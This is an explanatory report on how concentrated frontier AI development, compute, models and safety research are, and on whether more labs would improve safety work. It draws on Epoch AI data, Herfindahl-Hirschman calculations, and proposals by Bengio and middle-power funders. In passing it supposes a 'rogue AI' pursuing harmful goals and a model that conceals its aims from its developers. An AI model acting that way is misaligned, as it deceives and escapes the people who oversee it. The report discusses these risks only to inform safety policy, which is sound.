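# Concentration of AI research in a few labs and its effect on safety research

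## The claim and the terms it depends on

A handful of companies in the United States and China train most of the world's leading AI models. These companies are *frontier developers*, organisations that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Safety research* is any attempt to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Frontier developers do this research on their own systems, and universities, non-profit groups and some governments do it too. It includes *alignment*, the effort to make a model pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. It also includes testing whether a system shows bias, helps with weapons or cyberattacks, or fails in ways that appear only once people use it.

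Some researchers and funders hold that safety research would improve if more labs took part in it, across more regions and kinds of organisation. Some of them want more groups to study the risks of AI, while others want more organisations to build frontier models, which costs vastly more and may create dangers of its own. Proof that adding research groups helps would not establish that adding frontier developers helps too.

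### Who makes the claim

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. His essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) argues that regulation may fail, since some countries will have weak rules and some companies or armies will skimp on safety. Somebody may therefore release a "rogue AI", by which he means a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. Defending against a system cleverer than people would probably require an even cleverer AI. But whoever controlled the defensive system would hold enormous power, and might also lose control of it. Bengio concluded that no company or country should build such a system alone.

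In a short blog post, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio proposed a network of labs in many democracies. The labs would be independent non-profit organisations, although governments would pay most of the cost. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing resources. The rules would forbid any lab to use AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio wrote that the plan depends on avoiding a single point of failure, avoiding excessive concentration of power, and giving the labs strong governance with an international and democratic mandate.

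In comments to a US government advisory committee, Bengio likened the planned labs to university labs, except that they would do classified work and share it only within the network. His reason was that a criminal, or a rogue AI with internet access, could read about a published defence and design an attack around it.

The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a call for proposals with a deadline of 23 October 2026. The foundation and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, expect to spend around $10 million, mostly in grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. A *middle power* is a country with some AI capacity that cannot match the United States or China on its own; the funders have in mind countries such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their central claim is that AI development is more likely to be safe and to benefit people widely if more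 democracies shape it. They think the first systems able to automate AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China, but that other countries can contribute as independent evaluators, neutral parties who verify agreements, suppliers to the chip industry and sources of talent. Bengio is one of the call's six advisers.

Aditya Vashistha, who leads the Global AI Initiative at Cornell University, focuses on people who use AI but have no part in designing it. In his TIME essay, *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), he objects that most of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), he cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the United States received roughly 72 per cent of new AI computing capacity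 between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 per cent, and all other countries combined 18 per cent.

An objection of this kind is partly about justice. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan gives two separate reasons to bring poorer countries into international talks. They have expertise to offer, and it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply. The argument from expertise is a prediction that could turn out to be false, but the ethical argument would hold even if no newcomer ever improved a safety test.

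### How more labs could improve safety research

Between "more labs" and "better safety research" lie four separate mechanisms, any of which may work where the others fail.

**Different people choose different problems.** Employers, funders and surroundings all influence what a researcher works on. Bengio gives the commercial example of an AI that cannot act autonomously, which is safer but has far fewer uses that a company can sell, so a firm seeking market share has a reason to pass it over. The Hindustan Times editorial *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* makes a similar point about the Global South, whose languages, public services and research interests are not the commercial priorities of a few Californian firms. New labs add variety only if they choose their own problems. A lab that shares universities, conferences and funders with the old ones may well settle on the same problems.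 Bengio's historical evidence is also less clear than he suggests. He points out that the advances behind deep learning came from just a few labs, which supports his case for friendly competition between independent groups but also suggests that a field can change course without a very broad base.

**Local knowledge reveals failures that others miss.** Vashistha gave examples at a New York event that Chandran described in *The Great AI Divide* (2026). He recalled that when ChatGPT was new, asking it what a Muslim man looks like produced a single stereotype of a man with a headscarf and a white beard. He granted that developers have since reduced such biases, but he considers them still deeply rooted. Many safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) ignore prejudice against disabled people, and most countries in the Global South have no preference data, the records of people's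 preferred answers that developers use to train models. Adan adds that some of these countries have firsthand knowledge of the AI supply chain because their workers collect and label its data. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through Global Majority perspectives*, went further and invited authors to question Western definitions of AI safety. Local knowledge is most clearly relevant to failures that vary with language, culture or use. It is much less clear that it would help catch a model that conceals its aims from its developers.

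**Separate groups check one another.** A company that tests its own model before a launch has a stake in the result, which is one reason the Astralis Foundation wants middle powers to supply independent evaluators. Bengio wants the labs in his network to check one another's power as well as their findings. If one lab produced a rogue AI, the others would already have shared in its progress and could field several well-behaved systems at least as capable. But a second group's check adds little if both groups overlook the same things. Sharing all their results would help the labs in Bengio's network learn faster, but they may also come to share blind spots, and the network's secrecy would keep outside critics from pointing these out.

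**No single company or government can stop the work.** Bengio's example is a democracy that leads the world in AI and then stops being a democracy. A milder case occurred in 2026, when the US government abruptly forced Anthropic, a leading American developer, to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline, according to an interview in Hindustan Times' *The AI rationale is shifting, to cost and trust*. Any outside researcher whose project depended on those models would have lost access to them immediately. Officials justified the order on national security and cybersecurity grounds, so someone worried about dangerous models might consider it a success. Preventing governments from halting useful research would also prevent them from halting a reckless project.

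The opposing argument is that more frontier developers would race harder, since each would have a smaller lead and so less room for caution. Kumari (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads*, describes the dilemma Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees between giving safety measures time to catch up and delaying so long that China could close the gap. Bengio also feared an arms race, which is why he would ban the pursuit of dominance. This objection has little force against groups that study AI without building frontier models.

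### Which kind of diversity

"Diverse" can refer to the countries in which labs work, the types of organisation they are, their funders, the languages they study or the methods they use. Labs can be diverse in one of these ways and not in another. Bengio's network would be diverse by country but rather uniform by organisation, because every lab would be a non-profit with the same mission and common standards, and governments would be the network's main funders.

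A field can be spread across many places and still be narrow if its funding comes from few sources. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, another call for proposals from 2026, offers money, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco, Berlin and Cape Town. The institute presents the programme as a remedy for the centralisation of computing power and talent, and in a companion text, *Coordination and accountability*, it warns against handing all power to one model, lab or government. The hubs give people more places to work, but they don't add funders, because the same institute selects the projects in all three cities.

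*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main language processing conferences and workshops, and found a significant and growing gap between English and other languages. Even languages with plenty of available text received minimal attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own. A new lab in Amsterdam or Singapore would not help close this gap if it tested models only in English, but a team in Boston would if it worked on Hindi. Vashistha's example of disability is similarly independent of geography, since the benchmarks neglect disabled people in rich countries too.

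Differences in method are the hardest kind to count and perhaps matter most for checking results. Two labs on the same street, one questioning a model from outside and the other examining its internal computations, may differ more than two labs on different continents.

Each mechanism therefore requires a particular kind of diversity, and a count of countries alone is a poor measure of any of these kinds. Local knowledge requires people from the place or speakers of the language. Mutual checks require different methods and data. Work that needs to survive a hostile government or a bankrupt sponsor must be spread across several jurisdictions and funding sources.

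### More research groups or more frontier developers

Some projects clearly add safety research groups. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* covers the launch of a network of research institutions in Asia, Africa and Latin America that will evaluate the effects of AI in their own settings. Its members can do this work without training a frontier model. Most of the work the Astralis Foundation describes is of the same type.

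*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power and talent to build competitive frontier models. It estimates that the computing capacity within their reach would probably suffice for the next few years, but that keeping up after that would probably require much more investment. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who left those countries years ago to work for American companies.

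Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and another of the Astralis advisers, estimated in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or 50,000 times the Astralis budget. He guessed that the builders would need some 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips. They would also need American coding agents, at least at first, and the US government could withhold both the chips and the agents. Leicht thinks a coalition of rich democracies could afford the project but doubts that they will spend the money. He argues for it on grounds of sovereignty rather than better safety research, because a country with no frontier model of its own depends on the goodwill of a country that has one.

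Spending by the existing companies helps explain his doubts. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match that.

Bengio's proposed network of labs would be partly a safety research effort and partly a frontier developer. Its purpose is safety and it would sell nothing. But its defensive systems would have to surpass the best rogue AI anyone could build from published research, so its labs would be frontier developers in everything except commerce. The arguments for extra research groups apply to these labs, and so do the expense and at least some of the danger of a race.

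### How to measure concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few holders have most of some total, such as chips, models, papers or citations. The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest holders, but it does not show how that share is divided among them. Two labs with 35 per cent each have the same combined share as two labs with 60 and 10 per cent.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard tool of competition policy, takes every holder into account. To calculate it, square each holder's percentage share and add up the squares:

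HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose that four labs produce 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the papers in a field. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of these shares, so it equals 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. The index ranges from near zero, when many labs each produce a tiny share, to 10,000 (100²), when one lab produces every paper.

The HHI is easier to picture as a number of equal-sized labs. If *n* labs have equal shares, each has 100/*n* per cent, and the sum of the squares is *n* × (100/*n*)², or 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI therefore gives the number of equal labs that would produce the same index. An HHI of 3,000 gives 3.3, so this field of four labs is as concentrated as one with 3.3 labs of equal size.

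| Who holds the total | Shares (%) | Top two (%) | HHI | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 70 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Five labs, one dominant | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| The original four labs, counted as two countries | 60, 40 | 100 | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| The original four labs, counted by their only funder | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The last two rows show how much the index depends on the unit. They assume that the labs with 40 and 20 per cent are in one country and the other two in another, and that one foundation funds all four. The index more than triples even though the labs and their papers stay the same. An HHI therefore means little until its user specifies what the holders are and what they hold.

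The 2023 merger guidelines of the American competition authorities called a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) was above 1,800. That threshold concerns firms' power over their customers, and there is no particular reason to think that research begins to suffer at the same point. The index also gives small groups almost no weight. Ten new groups with half a per cent of the papers each would add only 2.5 points to the total, even if one of them had the idea that everybody else later took up. A low HHI for labs doesn't guarantee variety in their work either, since a hundred equal labs could all study one problem. An HHI can also be calculated from each topic's share of the papers, and it may differ widely from the HHI for labs.

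### What would show a change in direction

*Research direction* is how a field divides its effort among problems and methods. It is distinct from the amount and quality of the work. A new lab could double the number of papers on a familiar problem, or write better ones, without changing the field's direction.

To show that a new entrant changed the direction of safety research, one must establish both that the topics shifted in a way they would not have without the entrant and that other groups adopted the new topic or method.

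A difference between two groups' topics is a simpler kind of evidence, but it proves less, as an invented example shows. Existing labs publish 1,000 safety papers a year, of which 20, or 2 per cent, deal with failures in Indonesian. A new lab opens in Jakarta and publishes 20 papers, of which 12, or 60 per cent, deal with Indonesian. The two groups differ greatly, but the topic's share of the whole field rises only from 2 per cent to 3.1 per cent.

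The lab may not have caused even that small rise. Its researchers may already have been interested in Indonesian and might have written the same 12 papers at their old universities. If they would otherwise have worked on something else, the lab has added research that the field lacked. That is valuable, but the other labs still devote 2 per cent of their papers to the topic. The case that the lab changed the direction of research becomes strong only if the existing labs change too. For example, they might go from 20 papers to 50 and use a test that the Jakarta lab designed, while their work on comparable languages without a new lab stays flat.

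The comparison with other languages matters because a topic can spread for reasons unrelated to the newcomer, such as a scandal or a new market. Researchers can also estimate what would have happened without the newcomer by comparing groups that won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. Adoption also comes in degrees. A citation means little because it takes little effort. It means more when a frontier developer runs the newcomer's test before a release, and most when the developer changes the model because of the result.

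Real cases tend to meet one half of the test more easily than the other. The Astralis Foundation credits Britain with pioneering the AI safety institute, a government body that tests models or funds research on their risks, and notes that the idea then spread around the world. That spread clearly shows adoption, but it does not show whether another government would have set up such a body within a year or two anyway.

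Leicht doubts that adoption will reach the companies that matter most. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls it untenable to think that middle powers can substantially influence frontier development in the United States and China, and argues that safety advocates there should work on their own countries' response to AI instead. A policy advocate at a meeting in Ottawa took the opposite view, reporting in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* that a number of people who work on frontier models at American companies want middle powers to step in. The remark is second-hand and anonymous, and what employees want may differ from what their employers decide. Leicht's objection concerns governments' power over foreign companies. It doesn't rule out a company adopting a useful test from abroad because it works.

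## How concentrated computing power and frontier models are

Developers need a great deal of *compute*, or computing power, to train and run frontier models. An organisation can buy the necessary chips, rent them from a cloud company, or use a model that somebody else has trained. An organisation with the use of enough chips can train a model and watch how its behaviour develops. One with access only to a finished model can test it, and can examine its internal workings if the developer has published its parameters. A few companies own most of the chips, and renting makes them available to slightly more organisations. Access to finished models is far broader but easier to lose.

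Most public figures on the subject trace back to Epoch AI. Even the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), takes its model counts from Epoch AI's database. Agreement between sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had gathered the data.

### Countries

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for systems that could train large AI models. They counted systems that ran on AI chips, stood on a single campus and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when they started up. They found about 500 such systems for the years 2019 to early 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China 15 per cent. Britain, Germany and Japan, all strong in older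 kinds of supercomputing, had marginal shares.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, based on a comparison with chip production and sales. Coverage is better for the largest training runs, and the dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known runs. They believe that the overall distribution is representative, but the data depend on what owners choose to publish. Google, for example, says little about the chips it designs for its own use. If the dataset misses much of Google's hardware, it may well understate the American share, unless gaps in the Chinese data are just as large. Three of the four researchers also list Epoch AI as an affiliation.

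Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses a second method, which starts from sales to estimate how many leading AI chips each group of customers had bought by the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power, and their share had fallen over time.

The 5 and 15 per cent figures measure different things. Pilz and colleagues recorded where machines were located in a sample that ends in early 2025, while the later estimate covers chips that Chinese companies own, wherever they are. The later estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including smuggled chips would probably raise China's share only slightly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which would add at most about half a percentage point, given a world total of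 some 20 million. The effect of renting abroad is harder to estimate. Vashistha quoted 10 per cent for China, and on any of the three figures the American share is several times larger.

### The companies that own the chips

Most AI chips belong to *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres. In the United States these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that the five owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, the chip used as the standard unit of compute. Google's own chips, called TPUs, supplied the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s.

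These estimates are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes a model that starts with chip makers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. The model converts every chip into H100 equivalents by its specified peak speed, which may differ from its speed in practice. It also counts chips once the maker delivers them, sometimes months before they are running in a data centre.

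The published shares give an approximate HHI of 1,200 to 1,500, which corresponds to seven or eight equal owners and is below the merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800. This is the report's own calculation, not Epoch AI's, and it counts all Chinese companies as one owner and assumes everybody else is small. Google's 25 per cent contributes 625 points, and Meta's share, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10 per cent, contributes 100. The other three hyperscalers have about 36 per cent between them, which adds about 430 points if they are equal in size and at most about 750 if they are not, since none is larger than Google.

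The concentration figure is much higher when counted by country. The five hyperscalers are all American, and their combined 71 per cent share alone contributes more than 5,000 points. A government that can give orders to all five companies has more control over the world's compute than any one of them.

Even fewer companies supply AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A new frontier developer in Europe or India would not make the chip supply more diverse.

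### The developers that use them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute used by the five developers that Epoch considers the largest users. The estimates cover research, training and *inference* (running a finished model for its users).

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
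|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Owns most of its chips |

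The five medians give an HHI of about 2,200, also calculated for this report. Five equal users would give 2,000, so the leading American developers are fairly evenly matched. The ranges are wide enough that the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be reversed. The HHI covers only these five developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the estimates start with American developers because the organisation knows that part of the industry best, and they don't yet include the leading Chinese labs.

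Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide at the time, depending on how long new chips take to install, and concludes that the five probably used less than half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, scientific software and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, such recommendation systems used about half of Meta's chips.

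Plenty of AI chips exist outside the frontier labs, at least for now. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, faster than the world total. A deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. The cost may prevent this. The industry's annual spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, and the projected growth becomes harder to sustain as the two companies come to account for most of the world's demand.

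Renting lets a company reach the frontier without building data centres, but it also makes developers depend on their competitors. Google owns DeepMind and rents chips to Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $15 billion a year renting all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of its successor. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that customers may see several competing models that all rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. His article is a narrative review without original measurements, but Anthropic's leases fit his description. For safety researchers, such leases mean that two labs with different owners, staff and methods may still lose access to computing power on the same day.

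### The largest data centres

Epoch AI also uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to track individual sites. It covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing hardware, more than New York City's peak demand for electricity. The five largest are all in the United States and account for about 28 per cent of that capacity. SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft each own one. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, serves Anthropic, and Oracle's at Abilene, Texas, serves OpenAI.

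The largest AI data center is either New Carlisle or SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, depending on which Epoch AI figures one uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first in early November, at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. Epoch AI's database lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which would put it first. The difference between the two Colossus 2 figures is within the method's usual error, since about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. New construction is unlikely to add many new companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own three of the five largest planned sites, and the other two are a Stargate site for OpenAI in New Mexico and an enlarged Colossus 2.

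China's position looks weak at this level too. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But one site is a poor guide to a country's total capacity, and Epoch AI's coverage is thinner for smaller sites. The size of the largest site matters mainly to a developer that wants to train one enormous model in one place. Safety researchers who need to run thousands of small experiments can spread them across many modest data centres.

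### Notable models

Chips are an input to AI development, and the usual measure of output is the number of "notable" models released in a year. Epoch AI's staff choose these models by hand for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. The list does not include every AI model or rank the best ones. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so an international project may count for several countries.

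Stanford HAI reports 95 notable models for 2025, fewer than for the year before. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. These counts come from Epoch AI's database, to which older models are still being added, so they are not comparable with those in earlier editions of the report.

Among organisations, OpenAI led with 19 models, followed by Google with 12, Alibaba with 11, Anthropic with 7 and xAI with 5. DeepSeek, LG AI Research and Tsinghua University had four each. These figures give an HHI of no more than about 900, which makes the list of developers look quite diverse, but the index counts all notable models equally, whether they cost billions of dollars or a tiny fraction of that. Alibaba ranks above Anthropic because it released more models that met the criteria, which does not mean it is the more advanced developer.

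Measured by country, the same models are far more concentrated.

| What is counted | Date | HHI (calculated here) | Equal holders | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance, by country | March 2025 | about 5,900 | 1.7 | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | 1,200–1,500 | 7–8 | Epoch AI |
| Compute in use at five American developers | December 2025 | about 2,200 | 4.5 | Epoch AI |
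| Notable models, by country | 2025 | about 4,000 | 2.5 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models, by organisation | 2025 | at most 900 | 11 or more | Stanford HAI |

Vashistha's complaint that two countries make the decisions therefore has better support than the claim that a few companies produce everything. Unlike another start-up in San Francisco, a regional lab in a third country would make development less concentrated by country. A single lab can largely determine a country's count, as LG AI Research accounts for almost all of South Korea's models.

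Published AI research is less concentrated than computing hardware. Many countries have first-rate AI researchers, but far fewer have the hardware to train a frontier model. China leads in both AI publications and citations, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

### Companies and universities

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, at a US government laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By March 2025 it was xAI's original Colossus, with more than 50 times the performance and hardware worth about $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing performance doubled from 40 to 80 per cent from 2019 to 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold each year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public systems.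 At those rates, the gap widened about eightfold over six years, because companies spent much more on their systems.

The model counts are even more lopsided. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own, and universities produced one. Companies and universities produced five more together, so universities usually made the list by working with a company.

Individual academics have very little compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs, the chips on which most AI research runs, at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Even if all four GPUs were H100s, OpenAI would have had more than 400,000 times as many by the end of 2025. This compares one person with a whole company that uses about half its compute to serve customers,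 but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Public programmes help, but mostly on a small scale. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that shares computing power and other tools, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run its permanent successor. By comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on the country's shared academic systems between 2014 and 2023. More public compute may therefore go mainly to universities that already have the most, unless a programme reserves some for the others.

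In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied whether the shortage of compute stops academics from doing influential work, using 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, after checking its accuracy against 400 hand-labelled papers. They measured each paper's compute by multiplying the number of GPUs by each GPU's peak speed, using the largest configuration the paper reported.

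Computing power was much more concentrated than influence. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable figures, the top 20 per cent by GPU capability had 84 to 90 per cent of the capability each year, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations and 20 to 33 per cent of the awards. In this group, 14.5 per cent of papers were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of other papers, but most highly cited papers still came from outside the group. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much GPU capability was associated with a citation percentile only 3.5 points higher.

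This is good news for small labs, but the evidence has gaps. Only 38.5 per cent of the papers stated both the type and the number of their GPUs, and the measure leaves out how long the researchers used them. It also excludes experiments that companies never publish. Adjusting for topic removes any effect of compute on which topics researchers choose, and that might be one of the ways it matters most. Papers on AI agents, computer code and language modelling tended to report more powerful hardware than papers on syntax or sentiment analysis. If a shortage of chips leads researchers to choose syntax over agents, the study compares them with other people who work on syntax and finds them doing well. The study shows that a modest lab can have influence within a topic, but not whether the lab could have chosen a different one.

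A new safety lab with a few dozen GPUs could plausibly write influential papers on problems that fit its equipment, but it would need access from a frontier developer to study how dangerous abilities emerge during the training of a frontier model.

### Access to finished models

Most researchers don't need to train a frontier model, because they can use one that already exists. The most common form of access in 2025 was an *API*, a connection through which outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Stanford HAI puts 45 of the year's 95 notable models in this category. Researchers can use an API to test whether a model gives dangerous answers or treats speakers of different languages differently. But they can't see the model's parameters through it, and the developer decides who may use it and for what.

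The second most common category was the *open-weight model* without restrictions on use. Anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own or rented chips, examine its internals and modify it. This lets universities closely study models they have no prospect of training themselves. But few developers publish everything a researcher might want. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and released it as open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing basic facts, such as the number of parameters, about several of their largest systems. As a result, outsiders can test a finished model but often cannot establish how its training led to its behavior.

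Good models now come from a wider range of developers than chip ownership would suggest. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". According to Stanford HAI (2026), American and Chinese models have traded first place in performance rankings several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by just 2.7 per cent. An open model that closely matches the leading one on benchmarks is not necessarily a perfect substitute for it in safety research, since a risk may first appear in abilities that the open model lacks.

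Even a free model takes chips to run. The largest models with published sizes have about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Four standard H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, so the typical academic in the 2024 survey would have to rent more hardware, use a smaller model, or compress the large one and accept some change in its behaviour.

Access through an API can also end overnight, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models' weights were still on computers that Anthropic controlled, and outsiders had no copies. Owning thousands of chips would not have helped a safety group continue testing those two models. The group could have continued working on an open-weight model it had downloaded.

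## How concentrated safety research is

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who does AI safety research, because a researcher with four GPUs can still publish a paper, join a non-profit or win a grant. How concentrated the field looks depends heavily on whether one counts papers, highly cited papers, staff or money. American authors appear on about a fifth of recent safety articles, while a single American funder gave roughly 70 per cent of the field's known philanthropic money in 2025.

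### Papers

The broadest count of AI safety papers is *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. The observatory used a classifier (a model that sorts documents into categories) to search English-language records and found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. The annual number roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. American authors appeared on 30 per cent of the safety articles, European authors on 18 per cent and Chinese authors on 12 per cent. The American lead was larger among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, where Americans appeared on 44 per cent, Chinese authors on 18 per cent and Europeans on 17 per cent.

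These figures cover a very wide field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. It includes alignment and monitoring AI systems, but also bias, explainability and robustness (a system's ability to cope with unfamiliar or malicious inputs). A paper on a driverless car that misreads a stop sign counts as much as one on a chatbot that deceives its developers. The definition leaves out most privacy research, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify.

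To build the classifier, staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and looked for simple rules that predicted their labels, such as the presence of certain keywords. They kept the rules for which at least 74 per cent of the articles picked out were about safety, then trained the classifier on labels those rules generated. The classifier may do better than any single rule, but the observatory tells readers to treat its figures as estimates.

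The observatory has had trouble obtaining Chinese-language publications, so it counts only articles with an English title or abstract, which probably understates China's share. It also can't count unpublished research. Frontier developers, most of which are American, keep many of their internal tests private, so this omission probably understates the American share.

The Emerging Technology Observatory has published three editions of these figures. The first was *The state of global AI safety research*, and the newest, on its *AI safety* page, covers data through the end of 2024.

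| Years covered | US, all articles (%) | US, most cited (%) | China, all articles (%) | China, most cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40 | 58 | 12 | 20 |
| 2018–2023 | 30 | 44 | 12 | 18 |
| 2019–2024 | 21 | 30 | 12 | 16 |

Changes in the data must account for much of the latest drop in the American share, which appears to have halved in two years. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023. The new edition has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, even though American output grew by 66 per cent over those years. Replacing 2018 with a much more productive 2024 should have raised the count. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, staff had meanwhile corrected millions of author affiliations, which lowered some publication counts, and removed a commercial database that supplied about 7 per cent of the publications.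 Some of the decline may still be real, because output from China and India grew several times faster than American output, but the editions are too different to show how much.

An HHI calculated from these shares would be misleading, because the index needs shares that divide a single total and these overlap. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts an article once for every country where an author's organisation is based, according to its *Documentation*. A paper by one author in Texas and another in Tokyo therefore counts as a full article for both the United States and Japan.

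Suppose that 60 of 100 articles have only American authors, 20 have only Chinese authors and 20 have both. Counting each joint article in full for both countries gives shares of 80 and 40 per cent and an index of 8,000. Splitting each joint article equally gives shares of 70 and 30 per cent and an index of 5,800. Counting joint articles twice would therefore make the field look more concentrated. Articles with no recorded affiliation make it look less concentrated, because they are included in the total but not counted for any country.

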